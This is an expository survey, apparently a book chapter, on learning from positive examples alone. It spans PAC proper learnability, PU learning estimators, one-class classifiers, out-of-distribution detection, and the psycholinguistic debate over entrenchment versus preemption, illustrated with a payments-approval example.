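Asking questions does not help the learner when a policy may forbid one of infinitely many items. The learner could ask forever without finding the forbidden item, and Valiant did not allow the learner to accept that item by mistake.

### When the guess must be one of the rules

A *proper* learner must guess a rule from the hypothesis class. The closure learner is not always proper, because it may guess a polygon when every possible rule is a half-plane. Requiring learners to be proper changes which classes are learnable from positive examples, but not which are learnable from labelled examples.

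Suppose a company always permits rent, plus either travel or software but not both, and every approval in the sample is for rent. The closure learner safely accepts only rent, but a proper learner has to add travel or software, with no evidence in the sample for which one is permitted. If the permitted one never comes up and the forbidden one makes up half of all bills, the wrong choice gives an error rate of 50%.

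In 1987 B. K. Natarajan proved that a proper learner that may never accept a wrong item needs a class that contains the closure of every sample, and conjectured that learners allowed to accept wrong items need this too. Ben-David and colleagues disproved the conjecture in June 2026 with a small example. In payment terms, the kinds of payment are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and the policy permits only kind 1, only kind 2, or kinds 1 and 2 together with exactly one other kind. A learner that has seen both 1 and 2 approved cannot guess the closure {1, 2}, because it isn't one of the possible policies.

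But it can pick the third kind at random from a list of 1,000. On average, the learner then wrongly accepts at most 0.1% of bills, no matter which kinds the company forbids or how common they are. The chance that it wrongly accepts more than 5% is at most 2%. If the kind that the policy really permits is common, it will appear among the examples, so the learner can only wrongly reject it when it is rare, which does little harm. With the rent policy, there are only two options to choose from, so a random choice is wrong half the time.

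The condition behind this is *uniform exterior separability*. Roughly, the learner must always have enough different rules to choose from that no item outside the closure appears in more than a small share of them. Formally, for every η > 0 there must be a number M such that, for every finite, non-empty set S of examples that fits some rule, the class contains a list of M rules (repeats allowed) with two properties:

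- Every rule on the list contains S.
- Every item outside the closure of S belongs to at most ηM of the rules on the list.

The number M may depend on η but not on S. Ben-David and colleagues proved that a class is properly learnable from positive examples exactly when it satisfies this condition and has finite VC dimension.

When the condition holds, a learner can pick a rule from the list at random and will accept any given forbidden item with probability at most η. The condition is also necessary, because if a learner often accepted some item outside the closure, the target might exclude that item, and half of all the items that arrive might be copies of it.

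Having infinitely many policies to choose from does not guarantee that the condition holds. Suppose that each policy permits 1, 2 and every number from some starting point upwards. A learner that has seen only 1 and 2 can exclude any particular forbidden number by choosing a policy with a starting point above it. But all the policies on any finite list permit every number from the latest starting point upwards, so the condition fails. A proper learner can still succeed if the number of examples it needs may depend on the target.

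### Learners that need to toss a coin

Suppose every policy permits kind 1 and exactly one other kind, and the examples are all of kind 1. A learner that makes no random choices always gives the same answer, such as {1, 7}, after seeing a given number of 1s. If the real policy is {1, 8} and half of all bills are of kind 7, that answer is wrong for half the bills. A learner that picks the other kind at random from a long list is unlikely to choose kind 7, so the class is properly learnable only with randomness.

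A learner for the class that refuted Natarajan's conjecture can get its randomness from the sample, so it does not need a coin. Given 10,000 approvals of kinds 1 and 2, the learner can count the 1s and use the count as the third kind. If there are 4,973 of them, it guesses {1, 2, 4973}. When the two kinds are equally common, no count has a probability above about 0.8%, so the guesses are well spread out.

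This stops working when one kind is very rare, because the count then hardly varies. Ben-David and colleagues therefore have the learner guess {2} if it has seen kind 1 no more than 100 times in 10,000, even though this guess is known to be wrong about kind 1. Without randomness, a proper learner that must fit all its examples cannot learn this class. Suppose that one approval in 10,000 is of kind 1 and the rest are of kind 2. The chance that the sample contains exactly one 1 is about 37%, and from such a sample the learner must guess {1, 2, a}, always with the same a. If half of all bills are of kind a and the policy forbids that kind, the guess is wrong about half of all bills. With labelled examples, by contrast, any method of choosing a rule that fits the data will learn any learnable class.

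In November 2026, *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) proved that on any countable domain, such as strings of letters, one further condition is enough for a class to be learnable without randomness: the class must contain the closure of each single example. The policies {1, a} fail this condition because the closure of 1 is {1}, which is not in the class. But for one class on a much larger domain, the existence of a learner that doesn't use randomness can be neither proved nor refuted from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

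### Ruling out the worst case

Several of these impossibility proofs construct a case where half of all bills are of a forbidden kind that the learner has never seen. Lee and colleagues rule this case out by assuming a limit on how common such items can be. They borrow the idea from smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed to explain why some algorithms work well in practice even though they perform very badly in the worst case.

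Besides positive examples, the learner receives unlabelled items from a reference distribution D, which might be an archive of old bills. The real distribution D* may differ from D, but every set S of items must satisfy

D*(S) ≤ (1/σ) × D(S)^(1/q),

where the learner knows the constants σ (between 0 and 1) and q (at least 1). If σ is 1/2 and q is 1, a kind of bill that makes up 1% of the archive can make up at most 2% of real bills. With q at 2, the limit is 20%. The archive may contain plenty of irrelevant bills, but it can't leave out anything that is common in reality.

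Under this assumption, every class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable, including half-planes. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by (εσ)^(2q), so when q is 1, halving the error ε takes about four times as many examples.

The learner looks for a rule that accepts nearly all the positive examples and as few archived bills as possible. One such rule may not be enough, because it might exclude many archived bills that never occur in reality while still accepting forbidden ones that do. So the learner discards the archived bills it has rejected, finds another rule for the rest, and repeats. In the end, it accepts only bills that every rule accepts. With σ at 1/2, q at 1 and ε at 5%, this takes 40 rounds.

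The learner's output is an intersection of rules, which is usually not itself a rule from the class. Even under smoothness, no proper learner, meaning one that must output a rule from the class, can always succeed. Suppose that each rule accepts all the numbers on one side of some threshold, the positive examples are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the reference items are spread evenly from −2 to 2. The real items might run from −2 to 1 with a target of everything above −1, or from −1 to 2 with a target of everything below 1. The learner sees the same data in both cases. The interval from −1 to 1 is right in both, but any one-sided rule is wrong about at least a third of the items in one of them.

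The theorem also covers only the number of examples needed, not the computing time. Lee and colleagues provide a faster algorithm, but it needs further assumptions, and its running time typically still grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

The assumption seems reasonable when the reference collection is broader than the real one, for example when researchers compare confirmed disease genes with a list of all known genes. It is riskier for the payments assistant. If fraudsters start sending a kind of bill that the archive does not contain, the assumption fails, and no one could detect the failure from the archive or from further approvals, however many there were.

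## Learning with unlabeled data or none: 1998 to 2026

An archive of old bills contains both permitted and forbidden payments, so it can help a learner even though nobody has labelled them. Researchers who lack negative examples have worked with such mixed collections since the late 1990s. *PU learning* trains a classifier on positive examples and unlabelled ones, which may be positive or negative. *One-class classification* uses only the positive examples and draws a boundary around them.

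François Denis added unlabelled examples to the PAC model in 1998. His learner receives random positive examples and a random sample of all the items it will face. According to Lee and colleagues, the number of examples the learner needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

The unlabelled sample helps with the case that defeated learners with only positive examples. In that case, a company forbids one kind of bill out of a great many, and half of all arriving bills are of that kind. The forbidden kind also makes up about half of a random sample of all bills, so its absence from the approved bills is strong evidence that it is forbidden. Indirect negative evidence is most reliable when, as here, a sample shows how often the missing item comes up.

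Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, describe a simple algorithm that Bing Liu and colleagues published in 2002. The algorithm considers only the rules that accept every positive example and chooses one that accepts the fewest unlabelled examples. It can learn any class of finite VC dimension, including half-planes, if the positive examples are a random sample of all positives and some rule in the class classifies every example correctly.

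### Dividing by the labelling rate

Many classifiers output a probability instead of a yes or no. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to use one when only some of the positives have labels. Suppose that a clerk stamps a random fifth of the permitted payments and never stamps a forbidden one. The unstamped pile contains all the forbidden payments and four fifths of the permitted ones. The assistant trains a classifier to predict whether a payment with features x has a stamp. Since only permitted payments have stamps,

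P(stamped | x) = P(permitted | x) × P(stamped | permitted, x).

If the clerk chooses at random, the last term is the same number c for every payment, so

P(permitted | x) = P(stamped | x) / c.

With c = 0.2, a payment whose chance of having a stamp is 0.15 has a 0.15/0.2 = 75% chance of being permitted. No payment's chance of having a stamp can exceed 0.2, so an assistant that accepted only payments above 0.5 would reject everything. The right cut-off is 0.1, which corresponds to a 50% chance of being permitted. An assistant that only needs to rank payments by likelihood can skip the division, since it does not change their order.

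A missing stamp is weak evidence that a payment is not permitted. Of 100 payments with a score of 0.15, 75 are permitted and 15 have stamps. That leaves 60 permitted payments among the 85 without stamps, or 71%. Elkan and Noto's other method enters each unstamped payment with this score in the training data twice, as a positive with weight 0.71 and as a negative with weight 0.29.

To estimate c, they average the classifier's scores over labelled positives held out of training. A payment that is certain to be permitted has a score of exactly c, so the average should be close to c. In a simulation with 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, 20 held-out labelled positives gave an estimate of 0.193, against a true value of 0.2.

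The estimate is too low if some positives look like negatives. Suppose that half of the permitted payments are unmistakable, and the other half are of an ambiguous kind that the company permits only half of the time. The unmistakable payments score 0.2 and the ambiguous ones score 0.1, so the average is 0.15. The assistant then gives the ambiguous payments a 67% chance of being permitted, instead of the correct 50%, and gives the unmistakable ones an impossible 133%. Using the highest score instead of the average would give the right answer here, but Elkan and Noto advise against it because it depends on a single example.

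They wanted to find proteins missing from a specialised database of proteins that help carry signals across cell membranes. When asked for proteins that do not belong in it, a biologist could only answer "all other proteins". Their test data included 4,906 records from a general database, and they had already identified 348 of these by hand as missing proteins. Both methods did better than the best earlier method.

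### When some positives rarely get labels

Labeled examples are seldom a random sample. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* that blocklists mostly contain well-known kinds of malicious software, and that doctors mostly diagnose well-understood diseases. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) gives the example of companies learning more about their active customers than about the others.

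The chance that a positive item gets a label is its *propensity score*, e(x). If it varies between items, e(x) replaces the constant c in Elkan and Noto's equation, and a labelling score no longer corresponds to a single probability of being positive. A score of 0.15 could come from an item with a 75% chance of being positive and a propensity of 0.2, one that is certainly positive and has a propensity of 0.15, or one with a 15% chance of being positive and a propensity of 1. The labels alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

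Suppose that rent and travel each make up a quarter of all bills, and that the company permits both and forbids everything else. The clerk stamps 60% of the rent bills but only 5% of the travel bills. The average score of the stamped bills is about 0.56, so the assistant gives a travel bill a 0.05/0.56 = 9% chance of being permitted. This estimate is far too low because the clerk seldom stamps travel bills, even though the company permits them all.

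Methods that correct for this need further assumptions. Kumagai and colleagues list several, for example that positives and negatives never look alike or that the propensity follows a particular formula. Estimating propensities with a flexible model can also fail. *PUe* (2026) warns that such a model may give estimates near 1 for every labelled item and near 0 for every unlabelled one, which reproduces the labels without correcting anything.

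Kumagai and colleagues instead use extra information about the labelled positives, such as a radiologist's rating of how likely a tumour is to be cancerous. Dividing the labelling score by this probability gives the propensity. For ranking items, the ratings need not be accurate probabilities, as long as they put them in the right order. This seems better than guessing a formula, but an archive of stamped bills contains no such ratings.

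### Measuring errors on unseen negatives

Instead of correcting a classifier's output, one can correct the error that it minimises in training. Let π be the share of positives among all items. A classifier can reject positives or accept negatives. The labelled positives show how often it does the first. To estimate the second, take the share of all items that it accepts and subtract the positives among them. This gives

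error = π × (share of positives rejected) + (share of unlabelled items accepted) − π × (share of positives accepted).

In 2014 and 2015, Marthinus du Plessis and colleagues developed an *unbiased risk estimator*, which estimates a classifier's error from positive and unlabelled examples. Suppose that 40% of all bills are permitted, and that a classifier accepts 90% of the known permitted bills and 45% of the unlabelled ones. It wrongly rejects 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of all bills and wrongly accepts 0.45 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 9%, so its estimated error is 13%. For any fixed classifier, the estimate is right on average if the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. In training, a smooth penalty replaces the count of errors.

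Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, showed why the formula fails with large neural networks. A flexible network can memorise the labelled positives and reject every unlabelled item in the training data, and the formula then gives an error of 0 + 0 − 0.4, or minus 40%. They trained a network with nearly 80,000 parameters to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. Its estimated error on the training data fell below zero while its error on new digits rose.

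The last two terms of the formula together estimate how many negatives the classifier accepts, a number that cannot be below zero. Kiryo and colleagues therefore replace the sum of these terms with zero whenever it falls below zero. When this happens on a small batch of training data, their algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorising. The new estimate is slightly too high on average, but for a fixed classifier this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grow.

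In experiments on four datasets with 1,000 labelled positives each, the change stopped the overfitting. On three of them, the network also beat one trained on the same positives and a few hundred labelled negatives, but no unlabelled data. The method still requires a value for π, and underestimating it did more harm than overestimating it.

### How much data, and what if π is unknown?

Mansouri and Ben-David worked out how many examples PU learning needs when π is unknown. If the labels are random and some rule in the class is exactly right, about d/ε positive examples and d/ε unlabelled ones are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. No learner can succeed with many fewer positives.

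The minimum number of unlabelled examples depends on a quantity called the *claw number*. Half-planes have a claw number of 1 because, for any number of points on a circle, a half-plane can include all but any one chosen point. For a class with claw number 2, there are sets of points of every size from which the class can leave out any chosen pair and include the rest. If the claw number h is at least 1, the learner needs at least about h/ε unlabelled examples. Among classes of finite VC dimension, the claw number is 0 for exactly those that can be learned from positive examples alone.

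Uneven labelling harms Liu's algorithm less than it harmed Elkan and Noto's method. If every part of the target has at least r times its proper share of the labels, the algorithm needs about 1/r times as many positive examples and no extra unlabelled ones. Travel makes up half of the permitted bills but only one in thirteen of the stamped ones, so r is about 0.15 and the assistant needs between six and seven times as many stamped bills. A stamped travel bill shows that the company permits such bills, however rare the stamps are. This inference assumes that some rule in the class is exactly right, so that similar-looking bills never differ in whether the company permits them.

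Without that assumption, not knowing π can greatly increase the learner's error. Suppose that all bills look identical to the assistant and that the company permits either 90% or 10% of them, so the approvals and the unlabelled bills look the same in both cases. If the assistant accepts every bill and the true share is 10%, it is wrong nine times out of ten, whereas rejecting every bill would have been wrong only once in ten. Mansouri and Ben-David proved that in general the learner's error may have to be max(π, 1 − π)/min(π, 1 − π) times that of the best rule, which is a factor of 9 here. More data cannot reduce this factor, but knowing π removes it.

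### Choosing a model without negatives

Training a neural network requires choosing many settings, usually by checking which version makes the fewest errors on labelled examples kept aside. PU learning provides no labelled negatives for this check. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 17 methods on four datasets and found that many published methods had used labelled negatives anyway.

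They tested two substitutes. The first, an accuracy estimate equivalent to the error formula above, requires π. The second treats the unlabelled items as negatives and measures how often the classifier ranks a labelled positive above one of them. Hidden positives lower this score, but a classifier that is better at ranking positives above negatives still scores higher on average, so the measure can be used without knowing π.

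The substitutes often worked, though not for every method. On one image task, a method called Holistic-PU reached 82% accuracy when the researchers chose its settings with the true labels, but only about 50%, no better than guessing, when they used either substitute. Another method, VPU, scored 86% with the true labels, 85% with the accuracy estimate and 66% with the ranking measure, which does not depend on the classifier's cut-off. No method was best in every test, and some of the early ones did well.

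Published comparisons had also put some methods at a disadvantage. The error formula holds only if the unlabelled items are a sample of all items, but researchers often create test data by removing the labelled positives. If half of all items are positive and half of those get labels, only a third of the remaining items are positive. Putting the labelled items back among the unlabelled ones for that part of the calculation raised the unbiased estimator's accuracy on the same image task from 80% to 86%.

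Both substitutes assume that labels are random, so they can reproduce the mistake they should detect. In the rent and travel example, a classifier that accepts only rent is right about 75% of all bills. It accepts twelve thirteenths of the stamped bills and a quarter of all bills, so the formula estimates its accuracy at 117%. The estimate for the perfect classifier is 100%, so the assistant would choose the rent classifier. If the negative part of the estimated error were replaced with zero, as Kiryo and colleagues do in training, the perfect classifier would come out ahead in this case, by 100% to 96%.

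Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, tested what happens when labelling depends on the item. They took 14 datasets with between 1% and 14% positives and removed the labels from a quarter, half or three quarters of the positives, choosing them either at random or mainly from those that resembled negatives. They kept every method's settings fixed because tuning would have required negatives or more assumptions. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve with a quarter of the positives labelled. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores close to the share of positives.

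| Method | Random labels | Fewer labels for positives that resemble negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all unlabelled items as negative | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Unbiased estimator, with decision trees | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Non-negative estimator, with decision trees | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| PUHRF, a set of decision trees that assumes random labels | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| LBE, which estimates the labelling bias | 0.49 | 0.47 |
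| SAREM, which estimates propensities | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| iFPU, Zavitsanos and Paliouras's own method | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Decision trees with all labels | 0.65 | 0.65 |

PUHRF's score fell the most under uneven labelling, while the scores of the two methods that model the bias fell by only 0.02 or 0.03. iFPU gives extra weight to positives that are hard to recognise, but does not correct for the bias. Its lead over SAREM is smaller than the variation between runs. With three quarters of the positives labelled, no method's score fell by more than 0.02. The choice of classifier made a much larger difference, since the unbiased and non-negative estimators scored only about 0.12 with a small neural network, even with random labelling.

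They also tried to find misstatements in the annual reports of American companies. Misstatements often come to light years later, so about 40% of the positives were still unknown at the time of training, and nobody had to simulate missing labels. They selected as many of the most suspicious reports as there were misstatements, then measured what share of those reports were really misstated. Treating unlabelled reports as negative gave 17.6%, and adding iFPU to the same kind of network gave 19.1%.

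Another common approach is to pick likely negatives from the unlabeled data and train on those. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) found that, on most datasets, the items one such method picked included more positives than a random selection would have.

### Drawing a boundary around the positives

One-class methods have no unlabelled pile. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues introduced the *one-class support vector machine* in 1999. It uses a measure of similarity, called a kernel, to represent each example x as a point Φ(x) in a space with many dimensions. It then looks for a plane that separates the examples from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible. With n examples, it minimises

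½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) × Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where w and ρ determine the plane and ξᵢ measures how far example i falls on the wrong side. The machine accepts a new item x if w·Φ(x) ≥ ρ.

David Tax and Robert Duin's *support vector data description*, from the same year, looks for the smallest sphere around the examples. It minimises

R² + C × Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

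where a is the centre and R the radius. With the most popular kernel, the Gaussian, the two methods draw the same boundary if C = 1/(νn).

The parameter ν limits the share of training examples that may fall outside the boundary. With ν at 0.05 and 1,000 approved payments, at most 50 do. If the Gaussian kernel is very narrow, the accepted region shrinks to small islands around the approved payments, and the machine has memorised them. If the kernel is very wide, the region becomes one rounded shape that also covers the gaps between them. Testing on approved payments kept out of training can reveal that the kernel is too narrow, because the machine rejects many of them, but it cannot reveal that the kernel is too wide, which is the subset problem again.

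Both methods assume that negatives lie where positives are rare, but where positives are rare depends on how one describes the items. Suppose that half of the approved payments are spread evenly between 1 and 10 euros and the other half between 100 and 1,000. Measured in euros, the small payments are 100 times as dense, so a method that discards the sparsest tenth of payments discards only large ones. On a logarithmic scale, payments are as dense around 5 euros as around 500, and the same method discards payments from 1 to 1.90 euros and from 100 to 190. The approved payments are the same in both cases and don't show which scale is right.

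Such a method in effect compares the positives with imaginary negatives spread evenly over the scale the designer chose. PU learning replaces these imaginary negatives with a sample of real unlabeled cases. The closure learner doesn't need them, because it accepts only the cases that every rule consistent with the positives accepts. However, it needs a hypothesis class that makes this closure useful.

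### Can a detector recognise anything unfamiliar?

*Out-of-distribution detection* is the task of identifying inputs that do not come from the same source as the training data. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues studied image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to similar photographs of animals and vehicles, so a detector that rejected improbable images would have accepted the house numbers.

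Better models cannot solve this in general. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath proved in 2021 that no detector is guaranteed to beat chance without some assumption about the unfamiliar items. For example, a detector might accept 95% of permitted payments. If all the forbidden payments that arrive fall within the region it accepts, it accepts them all. It then does worse than accepting 95% of all payments at random, which would reject about 5% of the forbidden ones.

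In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues showed in the PAC framework that detection is not learnable in general if familiar and unfamiliar items can overlap. In the region of overlap, the best decision depends on how common the unfamiliar items are, and the learner never sees any. Even without overlap, detection is not learnable for classes of finite VC dimension whose rules can accept infinitely many items. The rules may be too simple to follow the real boundary, and the best compromise again depends on items the learner has not seen.

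They also found conditions under which detection is learnable. If there are only finitely many possible sources of familiar items, detection is learnable exactly when, for each source, a single rule is nearly the best both for the familiar items and for every collection of unfamiliar items that might accompany them. Detection is also learnable if a rule in a class of finite VC dimension separates the two groups perfectly and there is a limit on how densely the familiar and unfamiliar items together can concentrate anywhere, much like Lee and colleagues' smoothness assumption.

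## Entrenchment and preemption in children and adults, 1999 to 2025

A detector cannot reject unfamiliar inputs without some assumption about them. A speaker who rejects "she laughed me" is in a similar position, since people rarely hear this sentence or any comment on it. Psychologists have proposed two ways speakers might draw a conclusion from its absence. Both depend on how often the speaker has heard the verb, but they differ in which sentences count.

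According to *entrenchment*, every use of a verb in a familiar pattern counts against the patterns in which it has not appeared. "He laughed", "she laughed at him" and "she made me laugh" would all make "she laughed me" sound worse. According to *preemption*, only uses with the same meaning as the missing pattern count against it. "She made me laugh" counts because a speaker who says it could have said "she laughed me" if English allowed it, but "he laughed" doesn't because it describes a different event.

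Preemption is harder to apply to whole sentences than to "went" and "goed", because many verbs allow two patterns with similar meanings. Boyd and Goldberg (2011) suggest in *Learning What NOT to Say* that listeners predict what a speaker is about to say. If the double object pattern would often suit the occasion, but the speaker always says "explained the story to him", listeners can conclude that "explained him the story" is not available. One such sentence is weak evidence, because the speaker may have had another reason for choosing it or may have made a slip.

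Wang and colleagues counted verbs in transcripts of English conversations between children and caregivers. "Laugh" occurs 1,781 times, including 99 times in sentences like "she made me laugh". Suppose English allowed "she laughed me" and speakers chose it one time in ten when they wanted to express this meaning. The chance that they would choose the longer form all 99 times is 0.9^99, or about 1 in 34,000, regardless of the other 1,682 uses of "laugh". "Smile" occurs in such sentences only 15 times, and 0.9^15 is about 1 in 5. Preemption therefore gives a learner strong evidence against "she laughed me" but little against "she smiled me".

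Entrenchment counts all 1,781 uses, including the 99. Because every preempting use is also an entrenching use, the two counts often rise and fall together:

| Verb | All uses | Uses like "she made me laugh" |
|---|---|---|
| go | 316,515 | 1,295 |
| sleep | 8,614 | 33 |
| cry | 6,166 | 49 |
| laugh | 1,781 | 99 |
| smile | 724 | 15 |
| sneeze | 461 | 31 |

If people dislike "she went me" more than "she sneezed me", either entrenchment or preemption could explain it. Comparing "sleep" and "laugh" is a better test, because entrenchment predicts that "she slept me" will sound worse than "she laughed me", and preemption predicts the opposite. Researchers still have to take their counts from other people's conversations, since nobody has a record of everything a participant has heard.

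### Common verbs and rare verbs

In 1999 Patricia Brooks, Michael Tomasello and colleagues showed four actions to children aged three, four to five, and eight. Each action could be described by a common verb, such as "disappear", or a rarer one, such as "vanish". The experimenter used both verbs in familiar patterns, then tried to elicit ungrammatical uses, such as "he vanished it". At every age, children were more likely to make such errors with the rarer verb.

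Anna Theakston reported a similar result in 2004, when five-year-olds, eight-year-olds and adults judged 12 pairs of sentences. They tended to find "I dripped the carpet with juice" more acceptable than "I spilled the carpet with juice". In 2008 Ben Ambridge and colleagues tested three pairs of verbs (fall and tumble, disappear and vanish, laugh and giggle) and taught participants invented verbs with the same meanings. When used with an object, the invented verbs sounded best and the common verbs worst. In *Judgment evidence for statistical preemption* (2015), Robenalt and Goldberg call these results remarkable, because sentences made of common words usually sound better than equivalent sentences made of rare ones.

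Preemption explains the results as well as entrenchment, the account they seemed to support. Boyd and Goldberg searched a large collection of American English and found sentences like "make it disappear" ten times as often as sentences like "make it vanish". An invented verb has no past uses, so under either account people have no reason to reject it in a new pattern.

Brooks and Tomasello tested preemption more directly in another 1999 experiment. Some children heard an invented verb only in sentences like "The cow is chamming". Others also heard "Ernie's making the cow cham". When an experimenter asked what someone had done to the cow, six- and seven-year-olds in the second group were less than half as likely to answer with a sentence like "Ernie chammed the cow". They may have concluded that such sentences were wrong, but they also had a ready-made answer that the other children lacked.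 What children say is therefore weaker evidence of preemption than a judgment that the other form is unacceptable.

Inventive sentences are harder for entrenchment to explain. Boyd and Goldberg cite "The python coughed her back out" and a dinosaur story in which Aladar "swam his friends to the mainland". These sentences sound fine, although people often use "cough" and "swim" without an object and very rarely in these patterns. If every familiar use counted against a new one, the sentences should sound bad. Preemption allows them because "she coughed" and "he swam" do not mean the same thing as the new sentences.

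Anatol Stefanowitsch proposed a more precise version of entrenchment in 2008, in which learners compare how often they hear a combination with how often they should expect it. His corpus contained 136,551 verbs, with 3,333 uses of "say" and 1,824 double object sentences. If verbs and patterns combined at random, "say" would appear in the double object pattern

1,824 × 3,333 / 136,551 ≈ 44.5 times.

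The verb "say" never appeared in the double-object pattern, which would explain why "Dad said Sue something nice" sounds wrong. But comparing expected with actual uses counts against every common verb that is missing from a common pattern, including verbs that people can use inventively there. It also can't rule out a rare verb in a rare pattern, because the expected number of uses is already close to zero.

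### "The asleep fox"

English speakers say "the sleepy fox" but avoid "the asleep fox". They also avoid putting "afraid", "alive" or "afloat" before a noun, although "frightened", "living" and "floating" are all acceptable there. Many of these adjectives began as prepositional phrases ("asleep" comes from "on sleep"), but few speakers know this. The restriction applies to adjectives made of "a-" and a recognisable stem, which linguists call *a-adjectives*. Other adjectives that begin with the same sound can come before a noun, as in "the adult male" and "the astute comment".

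Boyd and Goldberg ran three experiments on a-adjectives such as "asleep", with 20, 20 and 21 adults. Participants saw two animals of the same kind, each with a label, and said which one had moved to a star. They had to use the exact label, but could say either "The asleep cow moved to the star" or "The cow that's asleep moved to the star". Some labels were invented a-adjectives, such as "ablim" and "adax", and others were invented words that looked like ordinary adjectives, such as "chammy".

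Before this, each participant watched the experimenter describe twelve scenes, half of them with a relative clause ("that's ...") and half with the adjective before the noun. In the first experiment, these descriptions contained no a-adjectives. In the second, two of the four invented a-adjectives appeared three times each in relative clauses, as in "the pig that was ablim". In the last, those two appeared just as often in relative clauses, but in sentences like "The hamster that's ablim and proud of himself moved to the star". Since English speakers cannot say "the proud of himself hamster", the experimenter had to use a relative clause whatever the rules for "ablim" were.

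The table shows how often participants put each type of adjective before the noun.

| Type of adjective | No a-adjectives heard | "That was ablim" | "That's ablim and proud of himself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar a-adjectives ("asleep") | 20% | 14% | 31% |
| Other familiar adjectives ("sleepy") | 78% | 90% | 94% |
| Invented a-adjectives ("ablim") | 62% | 24% | 89% |
| Other invented adjectives ("chammy") | 88% | 94% | 99% |

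Hearing six sentences was enough to make participants avoid "the ablim pig". They also avoided this word order with the two invented a-adjectives they had not heard, which they put before the noun 28% of the time, compared with 20% for the two they had heard. That difference was too small to be reliable. The sentences with "proud of himself" had no such effect, which is hard to explain by entrenchment because participants heard the same words in relative clauses equally often. Boyd and Goldberg conclude that speakers discount a sentence if something else explains its form.

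To show that small children can also reason this way, they cite a 2002 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues. Fourteen-month-olds watched a woman turn on a light with her head. A week later, most of the infants copied her if her hands had been free. If she had been using her hands to hold a blanket around herself, most used their own hands instead.

Yang objects in *Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence* that children hardly ever hear the sentences they would need. He searched more than 180,000 utterances addressed to children for relative clauses like "that is sharp" and found 65, or about 0.04%. These contained 46 adjectives, most of them only once. Eighteen of the 46 never came before a noun in the same utterances, so a learner who took this absence as evidence of a ban would reject all 18 in that position, including 12 that are allowed there, such as "careful", "jolly" and "washable".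 Most of the 12 were still missing from that position in a collection of 4.3 million words, about a year of speech to some children. By Yang's count, the method also fails to rule out nine of the twelve a-adjectives in the smaller collection.

Counting all uses of an adjective, not just those in relative clauses, does not help either. Adults used "careful" much more often than "afraid", and neither appeared before a noun, although "careful" can. Preemption would also forbid too much if applied in the other direction. "Green" appears before nouns thousands of times in the larger collection but not in relative clauses, and nobody concludes that "the ball that is green" is wrong.

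Yang thinks children learn the restriction from positive evidence that "asleep" belongs with "away". Adults say "fast asleep", "wide awake", "right away" and "right here", but not "right red". Eight of the twelve a-adjectives in the larger collection appeared with a modifier of this kind, while ordinary adjectives such as "amazing" and "available" never did. Yang's Tolerance Principle allows four exceptions among twelve words, so a child could extend the pattern to all of them. A child who had grouped "asleep" with "away" and "here" would avoid "the asleep cat" for the same reason as "the here delivery". But the child must already have learned that "here" cannot come before a noun, and Yang does not explain how. "Here" is very common, so its absence from that position is easier to notice, but a child who noticed it would still be using indirect negative evidence.

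Boyd and Goldberg's account offers a reply to Yang's objection that preemption would wrongly reject some adjectives. On their account, a single relative clause is not enough for preemption, and it counts only if the speaker could have put the adjective before the noun. Yang's example, "do you have anything that is sharp?", does not count because English speakers do not say "sharp anything". A listener should discount it, as Boyd and Goldberg's participants discounted "ablim and proud of himself". A child also does not need separate evidence about every a-adjective, since participants extended the restriction to words they had not heard.

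This reply does not solve the shortage of examples, and excluding sentences like "anything that is sharp" makes it worse. Yet children seem to learn the restriction early. In about 2,300 uses of a-adjectives by children whose average age was under three, Yang found only one before a noun, and it was "alive", which some adults also use that way.

Yang also reinterprets the experiments. The participants were adults who already knew how to use "asleep", so "the pig that was ablim" may only have helped them to recognise "ablim" as a word of the same type. Boyd and Goldberg say that adults already have this category, so their results are better evidence of how speakers extend a restriction than of how a child first learns one. Yang adds that hearing relative clauses may have encouraged participants to use more of them, because people tend to repeat constructions they have just heard. Repetition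 seems unlikely to explain the result, because participants in the first experiment heard just as many relative clauses, and those in the second still put "chammy" and similar words before the noun 94% of the time.

Yang's explanation of the last experiment is more convincing. Participants who heard "ablim and proud" may have concluded that "ablim" was an ordinary adjective like "proud". They put the invented a-adjectives before the noun 89% of the time. If they had ignored the sentence, the rate should have been about 62%, as in the first experiment. Boyd and Goldberg point out that the rate rose for every type of adjective, but it rose most for the invented a-adjectives.

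### Separating the accounts in English

Robenalt and Goldberg looked for unusual sentences that had no obvious alternative wording. "The magician disappeared the rabbit" can be replaced with "The magician made the rabbit disappear", but there is no equally obvious replacement for a sentence about a lifeguard who "swam the children to shore". They used 14 pairs of verbs, in which the common verb was on average almost 16 times as frequent as the rare one. They checked separately whether people agreed on a better way to word each sentence.

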